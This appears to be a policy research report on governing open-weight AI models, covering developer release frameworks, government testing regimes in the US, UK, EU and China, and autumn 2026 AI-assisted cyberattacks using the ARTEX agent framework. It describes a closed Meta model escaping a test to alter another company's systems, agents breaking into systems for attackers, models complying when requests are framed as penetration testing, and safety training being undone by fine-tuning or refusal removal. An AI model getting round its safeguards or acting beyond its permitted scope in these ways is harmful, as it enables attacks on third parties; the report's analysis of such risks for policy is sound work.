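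Most developers still set their own release standards. After the 2024 Seoul summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They point out that new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account. Vague promises in them therefore matter more than they did when the frameworks were only voluntary statements.

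Some of the promises are very vague, and some developers have not publicly followed up on theirs. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its latest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Mistral had published only a method for moderating input, with no tests of dangerous capability. OpenAI published far more about gpt-oss than its rivals did about their models. But the evaluation group METR (2025), which reviewed the gpt-oss tests, noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, such as which human experts it would have to beat. Without those criteria, outsiders could not check whether the published scores should have stopped the release.

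### A checklist, applied to GLM-5.3

There is more agreement about measures than about thresholds. Casper and colleagues compared four earlier overviews of safeguards for open-weight models. All four covered filtering training data and making models resistant to tampering. Three, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, also covered tampering tests, staged release and ways to trace models. The fourth, the published proceedings of the Columbia Convening, covered none of those three. Covering a measure does not mean endorsing it, but the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommends all five.

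A baseline can require developers to measure how well a model resists tampering, but it shouldn't yet make resistance a condition of release, because no one can reliably achieve it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. The table therefore does not require models to be tamper-resistant. It adds requirements on capability testing, marginal risk and documentation that recur in the proposals and official guidance.

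| Requirement | Evidence that it helps | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure dangerous capabilities, and repeat the tests after any major change | Good for hacking, poor for biological and chemical weapons | Partly: three cybersecurity benchmarks, none for biology |
| Try to tamper with the model, and report the cost and the result | Good: tampering recovers knowledge that prompt tests miss | No published result |
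| Filter hazardous biology from the training data | Mixed: it worked in small models but had no visible effect in gpt-oss | Not mentioned in the model card |
| Compare the model with what attackers can already use | Mixed: the answer depends on the baseline | Partly: rivals' scores, but no assessment of risk |
| Give access in stages before publishing the weights | Limited: it can give defenders time | Yes: two weeks with approved partners |
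| Document risks, limits and prohibited uses | Limited: it helps honest users but does not stop attackers | Partly: detailed test settings, but no safeguard results |
| Make copies and modified versions traceable | Mixed: signatures reveal changes, but estimates of ancestry are uncertain | Partly: names its parent model, but mentions no signature |

GLM-5.3 fully meets only one of the seven requirements, staged access, and the evidence for that requirement is limited. The evidence for requiring tampering tests, notably from Che and colleagues, is much better, but GLM-5.3 has no published result for them. Z.ai or its partners may have run such tests privately. However, a baseline that credited unpublished work would leave outsiders relying on the developer's word.

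Results for GLM-5.2 can't substitute for the missing GLM-5.3 results. According to the model card, the two models share a base model, and all of GLM-5.3's improvement came from later training. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks still more than doubled. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after changes such as this further training. GLM-5.3 supports that rule, because a developer that assumed the same base model meant the same risk would have missed the increase.

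GLM-5.2's safeguards were not reassuring. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests of offensive hacking and dual-use biology, although it had refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests. No jailbreak results for GLM-5.3 were published before its release. Such results might have shown how easily Anthropic's testers would bypass its new safeguards.

### Where the proposals disagree

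The main disagreement is over who decides. Tse and colleagues leave most decisions to the developer and reserve outside audits for models more capable than the best closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to define which models need testing. Özcan and colleagues want shared thresholds, with stricter conditions as models become more capable. Developers know their own models best but also gain the most from releasing them, so the case for an outside decision is strongest when a mistake would be hardest to undo.

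Proposals also differ on whether staged release should end in publication. Z.ai treated restricted access as a short step before publication. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might never be published and go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would keep some benefits of openness, such as outside research and private hosting, but a single approved user could end the arrangement by leaking the weights.

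Nobody has a good answer for modified models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a pre-release evaluation covers one particular model, and people may use its derivatives without any prior testing. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. The EU assigns responsibility to whoever makes a significant change, whereas Tse and colleagues look to hosting sites to monitor uploads. Testing every small variant would be impractical, but a hosting site could at least require uploaders to name the original model and describe their changes, and reserve new tests for versions that remove safeguards or add dangerous skills. This would depend on uploaders telling the truth, and those with the most to hide could share their files elsewhere.

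## What do governments test, and what do they do with the results?

Governments mostly test open-weight models after the weights are public, or shortly before, and use the results to inform people. There is no publicly documented case of a government test stopping or delaying an open-weight release. The United States has set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but it reportedly covers only closed models, and the White House has kept the review's rules secret.

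### The American mandate

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration asked CAISI to look for backdoors and other security flaws in adversaries' AI systems that the American economy relies on. It also asked CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST and CAISI were to write guidance so that other agencies could run their own tests.

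The administration was friendlier to domestic open-weight models. It wanted the government to support them and left the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. When the US Department of Commerce renamed it in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match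 Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and still examines adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence. It relies on voluntary agreements with companies, but it needs no agreement to test open-weight models because anyone can download them.

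The centre must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help the United States dominate international standards. These duties are in tension with judging American and foreign models impartially, which makes outside checks on the centre's work more valuable.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some press reports give 3 June, but the Federal Register's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both give 2 June.

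The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role in the work, and the order does not name it among those the director must consult about the threshold. The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

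The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The order places this period before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe it as the 30 days before public release.

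The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this. But the government has other powers. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with the company on security before the models returned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems a fair description from the viewpoint of a company that has seen a rival's models taken off the market.

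### The exclusion of open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion of open models comes from the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, this document defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The document also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them.

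Accounts differ on whose models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models from American companies. But The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American developers that Chinese rivals' open models would also be exempt from testing. The broader account fits the definition better, since a rule limited to closed models exempts all open models, including Chinese ones.

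*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the August meeting said they might add open models to the framework later. There is no public sign that they have. A Reuters report in The Straits Times on 24 November, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, described the summer decision without mentioning any reversal, and quoted a White House official on the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models. The exclusion therefore appears to stand in early December 2026, but the framework is secret, so officials could have changed it without the public knowing.

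A separate voluntary accord may address some of the same issues. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia publish open weights, but the reported terms do not specify whether an auditor would examine a model before its weights are released. No Chinese developer attended the meeting.

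### For and against the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. Some also fear the burden on small companies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. Chinese developers also have little reason to hand unreleased weights to a programme in which the NSA decides what counts as dangerous. A voluntary review might therefore delay only American open models, which Washington wants people to use instead of Chinese ones.

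The Action Plan treats the risks in American frontier models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. If open models reach the same hacking ability four to seven months later, testing closed models gives defenders some warning. But that warning is useful only if the lag lasts, and tests of closed models don't reveal the faults of a particular open model.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for reviewing open-weight models as well as closed ones. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which will let more people run it. MacCarthy argues that this wider access is no reason to exempt the newer model from review.

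MacCarthy's answer to removable safeguards is less convincing. He points out that people can also strip protections from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But the developer of a closed model can close the accounts of customers who do this. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. He argues that most users get weights from Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, both of which are subject to US law. A ban could work fairly well against casual users and against models too large for ordinary computers. It would do little about copies already on private machines abroad, and MacCarthy accepts that dealing with those would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

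A review before publication largely avoids that enforcement problem because no public copies exist yet. It is the developer's last chance to retrain the model, remove hazardous knowledge, give software makers time to fix flaws, or decide not to publish.

Such a test is possible even for a Chinese model, since UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. There is no public evidence that the result affected Moonshot's plans.

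The order's capability threshold would also limit the burden on small companies by exempting most of their models. People familiar with the framework told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. There is therefore a strong case for including the few open models that approach the frontier, although a voluntary programme would still miss developers who refused to take part.

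Both sides of the industry have money at stake. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned against "premature restrictions". Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

### Did CAISI have to stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report as saying that publication would pause while the government implemented the order, but that CAISI would continue testing and sharing its findings with other agencies. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks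 or biological weapons.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, understood it more broadly. A letter of 26 June from his office (2026) refers to an instruction to "cease the publication" of CAISI's findings on frontier models. Budd asked the White House to let the centre continue publishing where possible, and argued that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The letter cites the Journal, so it is not independent evidence of what officials ordered.

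The instruction, whatever it covered, did not stop all publication for long. CAISI issued a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 dated 8 July, more than three weeks before the deadline for the framework. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed later that month, and CAISI announced findings on GLM-5.3 in September. It is unclear from the public evidence whether officials exempted Chinese models, made exceptions case by case or lifted the pause early.

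The simplest explanation is that the pause exempted Chinese models, since all three publications were about them and the Action Plan had called for such evaluations. But the pause would not have banned all figures for American models, because the July reports included scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models as comparisons. It may have applied mainly to full reports on American models, especially unreleased ones. If so, the public would hear much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, and might reasonably but mistakenly treat this as evidence that American models are safer.

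### What secrecy protects

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on them. Publishing a benchmark of advanced hacking might also expose unpatched flaws or reveal which attacks worry the NSA.

These are reasons to hide the tasks, but not everything else. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies would see the framework's details, which leaves other developers and allied governments without them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

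Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works, which is a sensible distinction. A company needs to know what makes a model "covered", who decides, and how to challenge a mistake. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said that nobody clearly understood what would put a model "in the penalty box". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy group, has filed a public records request for the framework.

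Publishing a closed model's score on hacking tests before release could attract people who want to steal it, and publishing details of a successful attack could help criminals. Keeping test results secret offers less protection when the model is open-weight, because attackers can download the weights and run their own tests. Secrecy may then leave small companies and hospitals less informed than the people attacking them.

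The government could publish the method, the overall scores, the margins of error and a few retired tasks, and keep the current tasks secret. Outsiders could then examine the reasoning, but they would still have to trust the scores. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report comes close to this approach for its hijacking tests. An allied institute could also run the secret tasks as a further check, and the joint British and American work on Kimi K3 shows that the two governments can cooperate on such tests.

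### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas important to national security and public safety. But Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, points out in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the institute did not publish an analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking until July 2026.

The institute can warn the public and advise developers, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that the institute's technical credibility is Britain's best means of influencing AI safety, and that the UK should not copy any American ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the leading American models. The paper cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that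 about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The firm campaigns for open models and invests in startups, so its estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require its provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

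Recalling published weights would be much less effective than recalling a hosted service, and fines are harder to collect from a company with no European business. The Commission does not appear to have used these powers against an open-weight model.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

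Under the exemption, the controls would not apply to weights already in circulation, such as those of GLM-5.3. It is less clear whether they would cover future releases. If publishing a restricted model for the first time counts as an open-source export, the developer might need at least a simplified licence. The Chinese government would then have a say before release, which the US government has given up for open models.

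### What the results have led to

Governments could use test results in at least five ways. The table gives the clearest public case of each for open-weight models.

| Use | Documented case | Based on a published model test? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning defenders | The British and American report on Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Government purchasing and bans | Australia's 2025 ban on DeepSeek in government | No |
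| Advice to industry | CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek | Yes |
| Release decisions | None | – |
| Trade measures | China's draft export controls | No known link |

The warning about Kimi K3 was useful because it identified the kind of network at risk. The June order also created a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Test results from open models would be useful there, but none is publicly known to have led to a particular fix.

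Government bans have mostly come from concerns other than test results. Australia's Department of Home Affairs barred DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices in February 2025, more than seven months before CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models. The main worry was foreign access to data, which is a risk of using DeepSeek's service and does not apply in the same way to weights running on an agency's own computers.

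The United States has no government-wide ban on Chinese open-weight models, although the two House chairmen have urged one that would also cover contractors. Existing purchasing policy deals with political bias. The Action Plan called for the government to contract only with developers whose models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", and CAISI's censorship results could help apply that rule to a Chinese company. But an agency or contractor can download open weights without signing a contract with the developer, so the rule might not cover that use.

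Government advice has not visibly turned businesses away from Chinese models. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. CAISI's warnings may still have led some firms to add protections or choose a safer Chinese model, but usage figures would not show this.

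The disclosure plan in the same report would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hope this would discourage its use without a ban, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Customers would learn from the notice where a model came from, but not whether it had passed a security test or who was hosting it. A firm running a well-tested Chinese model on its own servers would post the same notice as one sending customers' data to China.

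The closest American examples of government involvement in release decisions concern closed models. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic's two models returned only after officials had worked with the company on their security. Developers of open models have made their own release decisions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

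American threats of trade measures also rest on allegations about developers' conduct rather than on model tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. By November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models. Tests of hacking ability or hijacking resistance would do little to support either accusation, because they measure what a model does, not how its developer obtained the chips or training data.

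## Can these measures reduce attacks when anyone can download a model that ignores them?

Tests and release standards can delay some attacks and give defenders time to prepare, but they cannot take unprotected models away from attackers who already have them. By autumn 2026, hackers were regularly using Chinese open-weight models in real intrusions. Most known attacks exploited weak passwords and exposed systems. When investigators know how attackers accessed a model, the attackers had usually used an online service rather than a downloaded copy.

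### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the evidence concerns ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one and sets a goal. AI agents then plan the attack, run ordinary hacking tools and move from one stage to the next. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen six groups use it. They include two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies.

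The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or buying API access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks breached systems or knocked services offline, but the NCSC saw no new vulnerabilities being exploited. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the tools often look for systems exposed to the internet and then try lists of weak passwords.

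An FBI alert of 13 November gives the most direct evidence about models. The bureau found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI's explanation that the models are capable, fairly cheap, and show no obvious guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports a second FBI warning, on 5 December, but it concerned AI-powered tools in general and so adds little about open weights.

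Microsoft said that the attackers who breached the software company ConnectWise tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts and that most of the targeting failed, though they gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. By that account, the November alert overstates the attack's scale when it describes the breach as giving them access to all of those accounts.

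### Downloaded or rented?

DeepSeek and other companies sell access to open-weight models through APIs, so people can use these models without downloading them. The host can still apply its controls to an attacker who uses a model this way.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed one case because the attacker's AI agent accidentally put the attacker's files online. In May 2026, a hacker in Zhuhai, China, gave a DeepSeek model a task and left it to work. The agent tried public exploit code against one product, then switched to n8n, a tool for automating office work. A search listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent checked about 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions, but it could not break in because their forms required a login. The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running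 commands on 11 other systems. The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own API, so the attack did not depend on published weights.

In October, the China-linked group Vapor Panda also relied mainly on DeepSeek, alongside a commercial model that investigators could not identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and that CrowdStrike confirmed the intruders had been active inside nine of them. A person directed the agents throughout. Amazon found other ARTEX users stealing the keys to AI accounts and charging the search for more keys to those accounts.

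The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This is the clearest sign of attackers modifying model weights, but it is unclear how much the retraining helped them.

Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, but it could not always identify the model, according to OODA Loop's *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. Criminals' advertising is unreliable too, as Google found that underground services claiming to have independent models relied on jailbroken commercial ones and open-source tools. Microsoft warned that no single provider can see all of ARTEX's activity because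 it can use almost any model, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). Published cases therefore probably understate private use.

The record shows that attackers like certain open-weight models, largely because those models are cheap and compliant. It is much less certain that publishing the weights made the attacks possible, since DeepSeek could have sold equally cheap and compliant access without publishing them. Still, publication probably lowers the price, because rival hosts compete to serve the same model, and it gives attackers an alternative if DeepSeek starts closing their accounts.

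### The case that standards change little

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren agreed with American, British and other allied cyber agencies that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking AI for well-meaning users. If they are right, a release standard would come too late and cover too few people.

DeepSeek does not need American or British permission to publish a model, and the US review of advanced models excludes open-weight ones. Existing copies would also survive any new rule. ARTEX, an AI offensive framework, is much smaller than a language model, but it shows how copies can outlast a takedown. Its author took the code down on 8 October. By late November researchers had found more than 130 variants, and the number of ARTEX servers had risen sharply since the takedown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt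 ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

Attackers misuse closed models too. *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (The Independent) reports that in 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used Claude to automate much of a campaign against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through an API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safety training.

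The burden of these measures falls on those who comply. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weakest. Countries without the chips to train their own models would lose the most. The paper's main evidence is the smuggling that followed American limits on chip exports, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The difference between chips and models probably strengthens Gomes's argument, since a file is much easier to smuggle than a processor.

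### What a standard could still change

These objections are convincing against a rule meant to stop attackers from getting any capable model, but weaker against one meant to slow the spread of the next dangerous ability.

Only a handful of companies, nearly all in China and the United States, can train an open-weight model near the frontier, so a standard for new capabilities only has to cover those companies. Many people can remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, but very few could build its successor. Old copies will remain in use, and better tools can make them more effective, but major gains in their underlying ability require further training by someone with money and skill.

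Developers of closed models have also had more success against attackers than the objection suggests. Anthropic noticed the campaign that used Claude, took steps to shut it down and warned the targets. In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI's safeguards blocked prohibited requests, and the company disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably steered the hacker towards DeepSeek, which was more permissive. One developer's precautions mostly move attackers to other models until the developers of comparable models adopt similar precautions.

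Chinese developers might adopt these measures for their own reasons. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, though one company's decision is not a national policy. The AI-run attacks from Zhuhai targeted Chinese systems, which gives Beijing a domestic reason to care about safeguards. The Wire China suggests that openness has suited Beijing so far but that limits may now be necessary.

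Even universal compliance with these measures would have done little to reduce the attacks of autumn 2026. Trying weak passwords does not require a frontier model, and models that can do it are already in circulation. Release standards can do more about abilities that open models still lack, such as completing long operations reliably.

### Do open models help defenders more?

Restrictions could also make it harder for people to defend themselves against attacks. This is the central argument of the July 2026 industry letter, whose early signatories included Google and Nvidia. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, partly because wide access helps people find and fix flaws.

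Hugging Face's experience that month is their best example. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, closed models' safeguards blocked the American company's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which also ran on closed models. The team finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model it could run on its own servers.

The episode is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that only published weights could have helped, because a closed developer can give approved investigators a less restricted version. But approval takes time, and a company in the middle of a breach may not want to send its stolen credentials to another firm. A model already running on the company's own servers avoids both problems. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because its business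 is hosting open models.

Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, published a reply within days. He disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The research so far partly supports both sides. Outside scientists could break TAR and evaluate data filtering because they had weights to experiment on, which supports the signatories. But they have mostly learned that safeguards fail when models are modified, and attackers can read the same papers.

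Hacking is also where the letter's argument is strongest. Once a model finds a flaw, a software maker can fix it and send the fix to millions of computers. A new vaccine takes far longer, so success in cyber defence is a poor guide to whether open models with biological capabilities would favour defenders.

Both sides have commercial motives, which makes their testimony harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their market position, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. These motives are a reason to give more weight to incident reports than to open letters,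 though they don't make either side's security argument wrong.

### Four to seven months to prepare

If open models take four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, defenders can use the closed models in the meantime to find and repair flaws. Published repair figures suggest that defenders are not keeping up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 5,083 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Of these, 217 (4.3 percent) were marked as fixed, and the other 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers.

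Comparing that with the lag requires knowing how long the 217 fixes took. Seven months is a reasonable guess, because selected defenders received Claude Mythos Preview in April. The table also shows a faster case, in which all the fixes came in the last three months. Its figures assume that repairs continue at a steady rate.

| Time the 217 fixes took | Fixes per month | Further fixes in 4 months | Further fixes in 7 months | Time to fix the other 4,866 |
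|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 | 124 | 217 | 13 years |
| 3 months | 72 | 289 | 506 | 5.6 years |

Even at the faster rate, maintainers would repair only about a tenth of the backlog in seven months. Clearing it within the lag would take 695 to 1,217 repairs a month, or 22 to 39 times the slower rate.

The real situation could be better than this. Maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open, and they have had little time to deal with the newest reports. Some flaws are also far more important than others, so maintainers could remove much more than 4.3 percent of the risk by fixing the few hundred most dangerous first.

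In other respects the figures are too optimistic. They leave out flaws that nobody has reported, and new reports keep adding to the queue. A published fix does not protect users until they install it, and GLM-5.3 has already turned new Firefox fixes into exploits during that gap. Many break-ins do not need a software flaw. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, which counts of repaired software do not cover.

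The time needed to fix a single serious flaw also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need four weeks to find and report it, maintainers need eight to write a fix, and users need six to install it, for a total of 18 weeks. A seven-month lag, about 30 weeks, would leave 12 weeks to spare, but a four-month lag, about 17 weeks, would be one week too short. A two-week hold on the weights, like Z.ai's, would turn that shortfall into a margin of about a week, provided attackers could not use the model in the meantime. Such a hold can therefore help a great deal with a flaw whose repair is nearly finished, but it does almost nothing about a backlog of thousands.

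### Comparing the remedies

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants American companies to release more open models. The leading developers are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes that companies using the safe harbour be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones, and the institute blames this partly on irregular American releases.

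The plan could reduce exploited reliance, and it would have outsiders test models before publication, which hardly any developer does now. It would not keep Chinese models from attackers, who could also download the new American ones. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, since they have to beat the Chinese alternatives and still be safe to publish. An American model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would probably be able to build browser exploits too. Evaluators might approve it because it added little risk beyond that of existing models, but approving models on those grounds would do little to limit hacking ability.

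Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could label or remove copies of models that have been modified to stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a copy. Removal would inconvenience casual users and researchers who need these copies for testing, but the spread of ARTEX after its takedown suggests that determined people would find them elsewhere.

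The companies that host models are a more promising place to intervene. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, about as much memory as ten Nvidia H200 processors have. An attacker without that hardware has to rent it or use somebody's API. US officials have considered imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Such rules could require hosts to look for automated attacks and close the accounts behind them.

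A duty to monitor would not cover DeepSeek's own service, and an attacker with stolen keys looks like a paying customer. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much regulatory risk would drive startups to "sketchier providers". The duty still seems better than banning American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers, which officials discussed and then shelved. Monitoring would catch careless attackers and leave evidence about others, while honest firms could keep using the models.

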